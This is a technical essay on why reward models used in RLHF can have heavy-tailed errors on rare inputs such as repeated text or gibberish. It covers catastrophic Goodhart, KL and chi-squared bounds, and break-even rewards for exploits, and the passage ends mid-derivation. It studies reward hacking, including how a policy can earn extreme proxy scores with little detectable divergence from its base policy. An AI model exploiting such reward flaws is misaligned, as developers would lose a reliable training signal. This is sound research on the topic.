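# Rare and adversarial inputs as a source of heavy-tailed reward model error

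## Reward error, heavy tails and the claim about rare inputs

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to predict how much people would like the response. Developers of language models use reward models because human judges are too slow and too expensive to rate every response produced in a training run. A reward model's errors tend to be modest on ordinary text, but some strings of text, including plain nonsense, can receive very high scores that they do not deserve. Whether these strings matter depends partly on how large the errors are and partly on how often the strings occur. Statisticians describe both with the tail of the error distribution, which shows how quickly errors become rarer as their size increases. If they become rarer only slowly, the error is heavy-tailed, and a standard safeguard in language model training can fail.

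### Training a reward model

Reward models are widely used because of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic pipeline in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they sample responses from the language model and use reinforcement learning to make those the reward model scores highly more likely. RLHF is now one part of post-training, which also includes reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

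The human data are comparisons, since people find it easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Every pair within a ranking became a training example, so nine responses yielded 36 pairs. The reward model trained on these pairs was a language model with its final layer replaced by a single numerical output.

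To get from choices to scores one needs an assumption about how they are related. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians. If the network gives two responses the scores r₁ and r₂, the model takes the probability that a person prefers the first to be

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

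Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of three points means 95%. Training adjusts the network to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log P over those choices.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary, and the InstructGPT team shifted the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero. The loss also penalizes large mistakes heavily, but only when they occur in the data. If the network scores the worse response of a recorded pair 50 points above the better one, that pair adds about 50 to the loss, and training will quickly correct the mistake. A response that resembles nothing in any recorded pair adds nothing to the loss, whatever its score.

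### Optimizing against the score

Write V for the true value of an output, meaning how good it really is by the standard that the reward model should capture, and U for the proxy reward, the score that training in fact optimizes. The error X is the difference between them:

U = V + X.

A positive X means that the reward model overrates the output. (Liu and colleagues define the error with the opposite sign, as true value minus score.) The zero point is arbitrary, so X is meaningful only once U and V share a zero. A constant shift does not affect the tail of X, so the choice of zero does not affect anything below.

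The language model before reinforcement learning is the base policy. "Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for a rule that selects actions, and here it means a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. The trained policy is the same model during or after optimization. Developers do not usually let it drift freely away from the base policy. They measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

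KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where π is the trained policy, π₀ the base policy, and the sum runs over all outputs y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A policy that gave only responses from the base policy's rarest thousandth, in their original proportions, would stand log 1000, or about 6.9 nats, from the base policy. One that merely raised the share of those responses from 0.1% to 1% would stand only about 0.014 nats away. KL divergence is an average taken over what the trained policy does, and a large change in something that remains infrequent contributes little to it.

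Training then maximizes the mean of U minus β times the KL divergence, where β is the weight the developers choose for the KL penalty. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave two reasons for the penalty in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output. It also keeps outputs close to those the reward model was trained on, which is the safeguard at issue here.

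When the objective has an exact solution, the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to π₀(y) · e^(U(y)/β). With β = 0.1, scoring one point higher than another output multiplies an output's odds relative to it by about 22,000. A high enough score can therefore make an output likely even if it is rare under the base policy, at least in the ideal solution. Real training moves toward that solution in small steps, using samples, and may never reach it.

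### Light and heavy tails

Suppose that one draws outputs at random and records the error of each. The upper tail of the error is the probability P(X > x) as x grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use the standard definition: the distribution is heavy-tailed if

e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0.

The tail of a heavy-tailed distribution shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential. Distributions that don't meet this condition are light-tailed. They include the normal distribution, whose tail falls roughly like e^(−x²/2), and the exponential distribution, which only just fails the condition. A distribution whose tail follows a power law, such as 1/x³, is heavy-tailed.

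The table compares the standard normal distribution to a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, the power-law example that Kwa and colleagues use.

| Threshold | Chance of exceeding it, normal | Chance of exceeding it, Student t (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 14 |
| 3 | 1 in 741 | 1 in 35 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 130 |
| 10 | about 1 in 10²³ | 1 in 940 |
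| 100 | about 1 in 10²¹⁷⁴ | 1 in 907,000 |

In a small sample, the power law and the normal distribution are hard to tell apart near the centre, but they differ greatly far out. Under the power law, each doubling of a large threshold divides the probability of exceeding it by about eight, while under the normal distribution a value of 100 practically never occurs. Other distributions have tails between these two. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, classify tails that fall like e^(−x^θ) by the parameter θ. The normal distribution has θ = 2, the exponential has θ = 1, and any tail with θ below 1 is heavy.

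Strictly speaking, no reward model that reads text of limited length can have heavy-tailed error. The number of possible inputs is finite, so there is a largest error, and the tail is zero beyond it. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range. The term can apply to language models only in this sense, so heaviness is a matter of degree and range and can't be determined by taking a limit.

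### The claim about rare inputs

The suspicion that rare inputs make reward error heavy-tailed rests on a chain of four steps, and they are not equally secure.

The first is that developers fit the reward model on ordinary outputs. This is clearly true of the classic procedure, in which few labelers have had to compare strings of random symbols. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons used responses from models trained to imitate human demonstrations, and a smaller share used responses from models already being trained with reinforcement learning.

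The data therefore leave the score elsewhere largely unconstrained. Liu and colleagues explain why in the simplest case, where the score is a weighted sum of features that the network extracts from the text. A model the size of LLaMA 7B has 4,096 such features. Comparisons can determine the weights only along directions in which the two responses of some pair differ. If no pair differs along some direction, an odd input that lies far out along it may get almost any score. In a real network, the features also change during training, and the scores of odd inputs are a by-product of how the network generalizes.

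The third step is that a few of these inputs have enormous positive errors. This does not follow from the second step, because an unconstrained score could also be low or middling. Random text may usually get such scores. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) reports that uniformly random token sequences score low, while a deliberate search finds gibberish that scores extremely high. The size of the errors and the number of inputs that have them are empirical questions.

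Optimization raises the probability of whatever scores well, so it will find the rare inputs that the reward model scores too highly. These may be degenerate strings, which are outputs with no useful content, such as a repeated fragment or near-empty text. They may also be intelligible outputs that earn a high proxy reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring rather than through true value.

Zhang and colleagues come closest to stating the whole claim in print. They observe that common open-source reward models often look light-tailed on prompts like those they were trained for. But they also observe that rare token sequences can trigger disproportionately large rewards, which may dominate policy updates even when most sampled responses receive moderate scores. They do not say that reward models are heavy-tailed by nature, and in one set of experiments they made the rewards heavy-tailed on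 purpose by raising the scores to a high power.

### Why the tail matters

Rare overrated outputs can do harm without any heavy tail. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a toy model that shows this. For example, suppose the base policy gives a good response 99.9% of the time and a bad one 0.1% of the time. The good response has a true value of 0 and the bad one −1, but the reward model scores them 0 and 2. On samples from the base policy, the reward model looks excellent, with a mean squared error of 0.009. With β = 1, the best policy under the penalized objective gives a bad response only 0.7% of the time, but with β = 0.1 it gives one more than 99.999% of the time.

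The error here never exceeds 3, so its tail is as light as possible. The damage came from a weak penalty, and it was visible in the KL divergence of 6.9 nats between the final policy and the base policy. Limiting that divergence to 0.1 nats would have prevented nearly all of the damage.

Heavy tails remove that protection. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, with a finite mean, then for any target M and any ε > 0 there is a policy whose mean proxy reward exceeds M and whose KL divergence from the base policy is below ε. Such a policy almost always behaves like the base policy but very occasionally produces an output with an extreme score. If true value is light-tailed, so that the heavy tail comes from error, a policy this close to the base policy has nearly the same mean true value, however high its proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues call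 this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" is perhaps a strong word, since the resulting policy is no better than the base policy but not necessarily worse.

For light-tailed rewards, by contrast, a limit on KL divergence also limits the mean reward, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the limit tightens. Kwa and colleagues show that weakening the KL penalty makes true value grow without bound if error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper bound. They concede that independence probably fails in practice, so light tails alone do not guarantee a good outcome.

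The theorem about heavy tails proves that there are bad policies that score highly on the penalized objective. Other policies also score highly, and which one a training run approaches depends on the training dynamics.

### A tail needs a distribution

The tail of a reward model's error depends on how the strings are drawn. A reward model and a standard of true value together assign an error to each string, but they don't determine how likely each string is. For convenience, the discussion so far has treated the tail as a property of the reward model alone.

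Whether reward error is heavy-tailed depends on how probable the inputs are as well as how large the errors are. For example, an infinite list of strings might have errors of 1, 2, 3 and so on. If each string is half as probable as the one before, the error is light-tailed. If the k-th string's probability is instead proportional to 1/k⁴, the error is heavy-tailed, even though the strings and their individual errors are the same. Finding a nonsense string with a very high score therefore doesn't establish whether the error is heavy-tailed. Whether such a string exists, how probable it is under a given distribution, and whether training finds it are separate questions.

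There are three natural candidates for the distribution. The first makes all strings up to some length equally likely. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (the word fragments from which language models build text), there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ strings of 100 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. This distribution gives every exploit a nonzero probability, but its probabilities are unlike those of any sensible language model.

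Another candidate is the base policy. The theorem of Kwa and colleagues concerns this distribution because the KL penalty measures distance from it. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) also uses the base policy, but estimates the tail separately for each prompt, so one reward model can have different tails on different prompts. (Rewards in that paper lie between 0 and 1, and "heavy tail" means that many responses score near the maximum, which differs from the definition above.) The difficulty with the base policy is that it may give a disastrous string a probability so small that no sample will ever contain it.

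The remaining candidate is the trained policy, whose outputs users would eventually receive. Liu and colleagues stress that optimization changes the distribution of responses, so accuracy on the original data does not guarantee accuracy on the new responses. But this distribution shifts throughout training, partly because of the errors one wants to measure. The outputs that matter under it are the policy-reachable ones, meaning those that a training run from the base policy would come to sample with noticeable frequency.

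*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a simplified kind of policy with a single prompt, that wrong rewards on sufficiently improbable outputs barely alter the course of training, even when the learning algorithm uses exact gradients instead of samples. This gives some support for considering only the trained policy and ignoring strings that the base policy would almost never write. In the formula for the ideal policy, however, a large enough reward can make up for any rarity, as long as the output's probability is not zero. The two results are compatible because the proof assumes rewards between −1 and 1, and how improbable an output must be depends on how long training lasts. The proof therefore doesn't cover enormous errors or very long runs.

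## How the input distribution decides the tail

An output that is very unlikely under the base policy can still dominate the ideal policy if its reward is large enough. The reward needed depends on the output's surprisal, the logarithm of one over its probability under the base policy. A one-in-a-million output has a surprisal of 13.8 nats, and an output with a probability of one in 10⁴³ has a surprisal of about 99 nats. A tail is heavy when reward grows faster than proportionally to surprisal as outputs become rarer. The proof of catastrophic Goodhart shows why this condition matters.

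### Moving probability into the tail

Kwa and colleagues begin with rewards alone and bring in the language model later. They take the distribution of reward under the base policy, shift it to have mean zero, and choose a high threshold t and a constant c. They then raise the total probability of rewards above t to c/t and lower the total probability of all other rewards, keeping the relative probabilities within each group unchanged.

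Rewards above t average more than t, so they now contribute more than (c/t) · t = c to the mean. The rest of the distribution barely changes, and its contribution stays near zero. The new mean is therefore about c or more, however high t is.

Write F̄(t) for the probability that the base policy earns a reward above t. For large t, the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one is at most about

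(c/t) · log( 1 / F̄(t) ).

If the tail is heavy, F̄(t) eventually exceeds e^(−at) for every positive a. The logarithm is then below at, and the whole expression is below ac. Since a can be arbitrarily small, the divergence shrinks to zero as t grows, while the mean stays at about c. Choosing c larger than the target M and then raising t until the divergence falls below ε completes the proof.

The table gives the full divergence for c = 1. The change raises the mean reward by about 1.5 for the Student t-distribution and by about 1 for the other two.

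| Threshold t | New probability above t | Student t (3 degrees of freedom) | Exponential (mean 1) | Standard normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.36 nats | 0.67 nats | 5.0 nats |
| 100 | 1% | 0.081 nats | 0.94 nats | 50 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 nats | 0.99 nats | 500 nats |

Under the power law, raising the mean takes less KL divergence when the added rewards are rarer and more extreme. Under the normal distribution, such rewards take much more, and the mean can be raised with the least divergence by shifting the whole distribution up by one, which takes half a nat. The exponential distribution is the boundary case, where the divergence levels off at one nat as the added rewards become rarer and more extreme.

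The theorem about RLHF needs two more steps because a language model chooses tokens rather than rewards. First, Kwa and colleagues multiply the probability of each output by a factor that depends only on whether its reward lies above t. Outputs on the same side of t keep their relative probabilities, so the divergence between the original and reweighted distributions is exactly the same over outputs as over rewards. Second, they build a policy that produces the reweighted distribution token by token. It gives each next token the probability that token has under the reweighted distribution, given the text so far. This works because adding a token to a text has only one possible result and the reward depends only on the finished text.

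Throughout the proof, F̄(t) is the probability that the base policy writes a string scoring above t, and the number of such strings plays no role. A reward model could give huge scores to a large share of all possible strings and still not meet the theorem's condition, if the base policy's probability of scoring above t fell fast enough as t rose. The proof also doesn't use true value, which matters only when judging what the extra reward was worth. The weakness the proof exposes comes from the logarithm in the penalty, so a probability ratio of a million adds only 13.8. Penalties that grow with the ratio itself, such as chi-squared divergence, behave differently.

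*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier blog post with the same theorems, points out that with a heavy-tailed proxy reward, the mean of U minus β times the KL divergence has no maximum for any β, so a heavier penalty does not help. The post originally said that an observer who saw only the policy's outputs could not tell it apart from the base policy. A commenter objected that training would have to sample some of the extreme outputs to learn to produce them, and that such large rewards would stand out in the logs. The post now says "difficult" instead of "impossible". The objection seems right for training as developers now do it. Sorting outputs by score makes it very easy to notice a policy that earns a reward above 1,000 once in every thousand outputs, even though this is hard to notice by reading them.

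### Repeated text as a worked example

Repetition shows how the base policy and the reward model together determine the tail. Suppose the base policy answers a prompt with k copies of some fragment with probability qρ^k, where ρ is the chance of adding another copy and q is a small constant because the policy rarely starts such a loop. Suppose also that true value does not improve with k, so any increase in reward is error.

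If the reward is ak for some constant a, a reward above x requires more than x/a copies, and

P(U > x) ≈ C · e^(−x · log(1/ρ) / a),

where the constant C absorbs q. This is an exponential tail, which is light. If the reward is instead bk², a reward above x requires only √(x/b) copies, and

P(U > x) ≈ C · e^(−√(x/b) · log(1/ρ)).

This tail is heavy, with θ = 1/2. More generally, a reward that grows as k^m has θ = 1/m, so the tail is heavy for any m above 1. The constant q doesn't change this. A policy that falls into the loop once in a trillion responses has the same kind of tail as one that falls into it once in ten, although the tail begins to matter much later.

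Suppose q is one in a million and ρ is 0.9, and consider the rewards 0.01k and 0.001k². At ten copies both equal 0.1, which is too small to notice. At 1,000 copies the surprisal is 119 nats, and the rewards are 10 and 1,000. With β = 0.1, the linear reward multiplies the odds of the 1,000-copy string by e¹⁰⁰, less than the e¹¹⁹ needed to offset its rarity, while the quadratic reward multiplies them by e¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. If ordinary text has a reward of zero, 43 copies are enough for the string to outweigh all ordinary text under the quadratic reward.

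The linear case is also unsafe under strong enough optimization, even though its exponential tail is light by definition. Each further copy multiplies a string's weight in the ideal policy by ρ · e^(a/β), which exceeds one when β is below a / log(1/ρ), or 0.095 here. Below that value, longer repetitions carry more weight than shorter ones, and no ideal policy exists without a limit on length. With a limit of 1,000 copies, the longest string outweighs ordinary text once β falls below about 0.084.

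How realistic these rewards are depends on the scorer. A running total, such as points in a game, grows in proportion to the number of repetitions, k. There is no obvious reason for a neural reward model's score to grow as k², and it would probably level off. The quadratic case illustrates what a heavy tail would require.

### How language models continue a repetition

The example assumes a constant ρ, whereas in real language models each repetition usually makes the next more likely. Holtzman and colleagues described cases of this feedback loop in a 2020 paper on why generated text degenerates. Xu, Liu and colleagues measured it in *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022). They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, then fed it 1,000 sentences from each of three sources, repeating each sentence 100 times in a row. With just one earlier copy in the context, the model gave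 more than 90% of the tokens a higher probability than in the first copy. The average probability then rose almost without interruption before levelling off. It rose faster for sentences that were likely to begin with than for sentences of random tokens. People rarely repeat sentences this way, and only 0.02% of sentences in the model's training text repeat the one before.

Larger models show the same effect more strongly. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested OPT and LLaMA models with up to 65 billion parameters. Repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. Repetition raised the probability of even random-token sentences from near zero to near one. Yan and colleagues suggest that Xu and colleagues saw a weaker effect in the earlier work because the models and training sets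 were smaller. They also propose that models learn repetition from their training text and extend it too far. In 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, the more often a word has already appeared in a passage, the more likely it is to appear again.

*Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) reports that repetition is still common in recent models of various sizes and can serve as a fallback when a model is uncertain what to write. In an experiment described in *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026), researchers inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, into the context of models that listen and speak at the same time. The more often they inserted it, the more often the models repeated it over the next 20 seconds.

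The ceiling that Xu and colleagues found supports a constant ρ for long loops, and its height matters because a model has to repeat every token in a fragment to repeat the fragment. If each token has a probability of 0.99, then ρ is 0.99 for a fragment of one token, 0.90 for ten tokens and 0.61 for fifty. Short fragments therefore have the slowest-falling tails. With a reward of 0.01 per copy, longer loops outweigh shorter ones when β is below about 0.1 for the ten-token fragment, but below almost 1 for the single token.

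If the probability had no ceiling below one, even a linear reward could have a heavy tail. For example, if the chance of stopping after k copies fell as 3/k, the chance of reaching k copies would fall roughly as 1/k³, a power law like that of the Student t-distribution used above. The experiments can't rule this out, because Yan and colleagues used at most 20 repetitions, and a ceiling of 0.99 looks much like a slow approach to one on a graph of average probabilities.

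None of these measurements gives q, because the experimenters wrote the repetitions into the context. The sampling method also strongly affects q. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) finds that the repetition effect is strong when a model always picks its most probable token, and much weaker when it samples at random, as it does in reinforcement learning. In addition, most of the models measured were plain text predictors, whereas the base policy in RLHF has had further training on good responses.

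Such training can change the kind of tail as well as q. Xu and colleagues then trained their model on artificially repeated sentences to make each copy less likely than the one before by a constant factor. If that training met its target exactly, the surprisal of k copies would grow as k², and the same reward of bk² would have an exponential tail instead of a heavy one.

### When a single exploit takes over

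A long family of ever-better exploits is the extreme case. A single exploit can also ruin the ideal policy, and working out when it does requires no assumption about the far tail. In a simple model, ordinary outputs have standard normal rewards under the base policy, so the unit of reward is one standard deviation. The model adds one exploit with base probability q, reward r and surprisal L = log(1/q).

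The ideal policy gives each output a weight of π₀(y) · e^(U/β). Over ordinary outputs these weights add up to the mean of e^(U/β) under a standard normal distribution, which is e^(1/(2β²)). The exploit's weight is e^(r/β − L). Setting the two equal and solving for r gives the break-even reward:

r = βL + 1/(2β).

The term βL is the KL penalty for producing an exploit that rare, and it shrinks as β falls. The term 1/(2β) is the reward, net of the KL penalty, that the policy could get from ordinary outputs. It grows as β falls, because a weaker penalty lets the policy find very good ordinary responses. Without the exploit, the mean reward would be 1/β and the KL divergence 1/(2β²).

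| β | Mean reward without the exploit | KL divergence without it | Break-even reward, L = 20 | Break-even reward, L = 100 | Break-even reward, L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 nats | 20.5 | 100.5 | 1,000.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 nats | 11 | 51 | 501 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 12.5 nats | 6.5 | 22.5 | 202.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 50 nats | 7 | 15 | 105 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 200 nats | 11 | 15 | 60 |

The break-even reward is lowest at β = 1/√(2L), where it equals √(2L). For L = 100 this minimum is about 14.1 standard deviations, at β ≈ 0.07. An exploit that scores below the minimum never makes up half of the ideal policy's output, at any penalty. Raising ordinary outputs to a mean reward of r requires a KL divergence of r²/2 nats, while producing the exploit every time requires L nats, so the exploit reaches r with less divergence once r²/2 exceeds L. The highest-scoring string that Kwa and colleagues found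 by search had a surprisal of about 1,340 nats, for which the minimum is about 52 standard deviations.

The ideal policy changes abruptly near the break-even point. The odds that it produces the exploit rather than anything else are e^((r − r*)/β), where r* is the break-even reward. At β = 0.1, an exploit whose reward is half a standard deviation above r* has odds of about 150 to 1. The probabilities of similar exploits also add up. If 10²⁰ variants of a string each have a surprisal of 100 nats and about the same reward, their joint surprisal is only 54 nats, and the minimum break-even reward drops from 14.1 to 10.4. For gibberish, the relevant probability is that of the whole group, because countless small changes may barely affect the score.

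When β is small, the formula overstates the rewards that ordinary text can reach, because it puts no upper limit on normally distributed rewards. At β = 0.05, it implies that the policy can find ordinary responses 20 standard deviations above the mean, which are unlikely to exist for any reward model. If the best ordinary response scores m, any exploit with a reward above m + βL dominates the policy, and this threshold falls to m as β approaches zero.

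This analysis applies to the ideal policy, but a training run learns from samples. The probability that a billion samples from the base policy include an exploit with L = 100 is about 4 in 10³⁵. Training may find repetition more easily than an isolated string with the same surprisal, because a response with two copies can already score slightly higher than one with a single copy, and training can then add more copies gradually.

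### A largest reward

The scores of real outputs have a maximum, so t in the proof above can't exceed it and the KL divergence can't shrink to zero. Kwa and colleagues still count a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if its values get large enough, but they don't say how large.

Suppose that a Student t-distribution describes a reward model's scores well up to a maximum of 1,000. The change at t = 100 worked out earlier still raises the mean reward by about 1.5, with a divergence of 0.081 nats. With normal rewards, the same divergence could raise the mean by at most 0.4. The penalty is therefore much less effective over this range, even though the maximum technically makes the tail as light as possible.

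A known limit on the reward gives some protection. If all rewards lie within a range of width R, an exploit's share of the ideal policy is at most q · e^(R/β), where q = e^(−L). For R = 10, β = 0.2 and L = 100, this bound is e^(−50), which is negligible. At β = 0.05 it exceeds one and guarantees nothing. Limiting the reward is therefore useful only when R is smaller than βL. Dividing every reward by ten doesn't help if β is also divided by ten, because R/β stays the same.

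Kwa and colleagues recommend a bounded or light-tailed reward to prevent catastrophic Goodhart, and point to Atari games, where researchers routinely clip changes in score to between −1 and 1. They also give a case where clipping does harm. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so clipping a trading program's rewards would introduce error by removing real extremes, and the program could receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

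### Noise or a separate regime

When the proxy reward is written as U = V + X, the error X can be treated as random noise added to the true value V of every output. Selecting for a high proxy reward then also selects for positive errors, so true value falls short of the proxy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls this regressional Goodhart. If the noise is normally distributed, true value is still higher than it would be without selection.

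*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, the blog post that began the line of work by Kwa and colleagues, studies how this changes when the noise has a heavy tail. It models optimization as a random draw from the outputs with V + X above a threshold, where the true value V and the error X are independent. Suppose the sum has to reach 6. If both densities fall as e^(−x²/2), getting 3 from each lowers the log-probability by 9, while getting all 6 from one lowers it by 18, so the typical high scorer has a high true value and a somewhat lucky error. If both densities fall as e^(−√x), the reductions are 3.5 and 2.4, so the typical high scorer gets almost all of its score from one source. When the error has the heavier tail by a large enough margin, that source is nearly always error, and the expected true value of the high scorers returns to the average for all outputs.

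Manheim and Garrabrant contrast this with extremal Goodhart, in which selection moves a system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. They write that the proxy may be too simple a model, missing terms that are negligible in the observed region but large outside it. The world may also work differently in the new region, as when wind speeds above an instrument's limits make its readings systematically too low. A reward model fitted on fluent answers and then applied to looping text or gibberish resembles the case of missing terms.

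In a critical review posted under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a reader praises the mathematics but finds independent noise implausible, because people usually worry about proxies that work in one domain and fail in another. Smiles, for example, are good evidence of happy people unless the world fills up with artificial smiling faces. The reviewer also notes that the post never explains what its underlying distribution over solutions represents. The post itself acknowledges that real errors will not be independent of value, that training is not the same as conditioning on a high score, and that U − V may be an unnatural quantity to single out.

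Even when error is light-tailed, optimization can fail to keep raising true value if the error is not independent of it. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value is standard normal and the error has a standard deviation of 2 for outputs with true values between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. Every tail is light, and the error averages zero at every level of true value. Yet the highest scores go almost entirely to mediocre outputs, because only these have any error. As selection gets stronger, the average true value of the selected outputs approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because the mediocre outputs with true values near 1 need the least error to reach a high score. If the error had the same standard deviation everywhere, this average would rise without limit, so removing error from the best outputs makes the result of optimization worse.

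The theorem about KL divergence is the same under either description because it uses only the overall tail of the reward under the base policy, but the two descriptions lead to different predictions.

If large errors are the tail of a single noise distribution, a sample can reveal them in advance. Under a power law like 1/x³, the largest error in a sample roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in sample size, so 10,000 outputs are enough to estimate roughly how large the errors in a billion would get. If large errors belong to a separate regime with a base probability of one in a million, a sample of 10,000 has a 1% chance of including even one. The other 99% of samples would contain none, so no statistical fit to them would reveal the problem.

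The two kinds of error also call for different remedies. Noise would affect outputs of every kind, and averaging several independently trained reward models would reduce it. Errors in a separate regime would cluster in recognizable types, such as loops or near-empty answers. Averaging would help little if all the models had been trained on the same ordinary text and had the same gap, but a filter or a few thousand additional training comparisons could remove a whole type of error.

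The two accounts also predict different damage. If the error is independent noise, strong selection at worst returns true value to the base policy's average. If the error comes from a separate regime, true value can fall far lower, as it would for a policy that answers every prompt with gibberish. Experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that true value, as measured by a larger reward model, eventually fell under continued optimization. Kwa and colleagues, who judge open reward models to be light-tailed, think that dependence between error and value explains the decline. They allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors instead, or that a better search would find heavy tails in the open models. This evidence favours the separate regime, though any strong dependence between error and value could produce the same decline.

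A separate regime should also take over suddenly as β falls. If the exploit in the break-even model has L = 100 and r = 20, it makes up 1.3% of the ideal policy's output at β = 0.18 and 99.6% at β = 0.16, while the KL divergence jumps from about 16 nats to almost 100. A developer who capped the divergence at 20 nats would keep the exploit to a small share of outputs. A heavy tail removes this protection, so in this respect an enormous error in one isolated regime is less dangerous than a smooth, unbounded tail of errors.

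Repetition can fit both descriptions. Looping text is a different regime from ordinary prose. Within that regime, the number of copies produces its own tail, which is light or heavy depending on how the score and the surprisal grow with length. A sample of ordinary responses would not indicate whether this tail is light or heavy.

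## Average error and the error an optimized policy meets

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on a sample of outputs. Training then changes how often each output occurs, so the average error on the trained policy's outputs can be very different from the one developers measured. Some theorems show that a reward model with low average error can still produce a disastrous policy. Others put a bound on the damage if training doesn't increase the probabilities of rare outputs by too large a factor.

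### Low average error with high regret

Regret measures how much true value a policy loses compared with the best possible policy. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, use a version that runs from 0 to 1:

regret = (V_best − V_policy) / (V_best − V_worst).

Here V_policy is the policy's mean true value, and V_best and V_worst are the highest and lowest means that any policy could achieve. A reward model has an error-regret mismatch if its average error on the data distribution is low but the policy that maximizes its score has high regret. Lukas Fluri, the paper's first author, defines a safe data distribution in a summary of the paper. For a given average error and regret limit, a distribution is safe if no reward model with an average error that low could lead to a policy whose regret reaches the limit.

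The positive result is that any data distribution that gives every output some probability is safe if the average error is small enough. For example, suppose that for a single prompt, with true values between 0 and 1, the reward model prefers a response whose true value is 0.1 below that of the best response. The model must then overrate the worse response, underrate the best one, or both, by a total of at least 0.1. If every response has a probability of at least p in the data, these mistakes add at least 0.1p to the average error, so an average error below 0.1p rules out this preference.

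Fluri and colleagues prove a similar bound for tasks with many steps. It is also proportional to the probability of the rarest case, and they show that it is tight up to a factor of √2. There are about 10⁴⁵⁰ strings of 100 tokens, so the rarest has a probability of at most 10⁻⁴⁵⁰. To satisfy the bound, the average error would have to be below 10⁻⁴⁵¹, which is too small to measure, let alone achieve.

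The negative result assumes a fixed limit on average error, say 1%. Suppose one kind of bad response makes up 0.5% of the data, and a reward model scores these responses slightly above the best true value but is exactly right about everything else. Its average error is only about 0.5%, yet the policy that maximizes its score gives only those bad responses. Lukas Fluri's example is a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. Harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space would be very rare in the training data, so a reward model could score them highly with hardly any effect on its average error.

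More varied data cannot always solve this problem. If there are more than 100 kinds of bad response that do not overlap, at least one of them must make up less than 1% of the data, whatever the distribution. A reward model with an average error of 1% could then be wrong about every response of that kind, and a policy optimized against it could learn to produce them.

The errors in this construction barely exceed the range of true value, so they have no heavy tail. Without a KL penalty, the policy moves to the highest-scoring response, even if its lead is tiny. With a penalty, the score an exploit needs to dominate the policy grows only logarithmically as the exploit becomes rarer, while its effect on the average error shrinks in proportion to its probability. Suppose β = 0.1 and true values lie between 0 and 1. By the break-even argument, a worthless response with a base probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰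 dominates the ideal policy once its score exceeds 11. An error of 11 on that response adds only about 4 × 10⁻⁴³ to the average.

Fluri and colleagues prove a general version of this for RLHF. If the base policy gives every response some probability, but for each prompt makes at least one bad response unlikely enough, then data from the base policy are unsafe even with a KL penalty. They also prove that regularized training produces a policy with less regret than the base policy if the average error is small enough and the base policy is not already optimal for the penalized objective.

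### A bound from chi-squared divergence

A more useful guarantee takes account of how far the trained policy has moved. The relevant distance is the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π₀(y) · ( π(y)/π₀(y) − 1 )².

The χ² divergence between the optimized policy and the base policy is zero when the two are identical. It grows with the square of the probability ratio, whereas KL divergence grows with the logarithm. A policy that gave only responses from the base policy's rarest thousandth would have a χ² of 999. One that raised their share from 0.1% to 1% would have a χ² of 0.08.

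Let μ be the mean error under the base policy. The change in mean error from the base policy to the trained policy is

E_π[X] − E_π₀[X] = Σ π₀(y) · ( π(y)/π₀(y) − 1 ) · ( X(y) − μ ).

Subtracting μ makes no difference to the sum, because the ratio minus one averages zero under the base policy. The right-hand side is now the average of a product. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, such an average is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares, so

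E_π[X] − E_π₀[X] ≤ √( χ²(π ‖ π₀) · Var_π₀(X) ).

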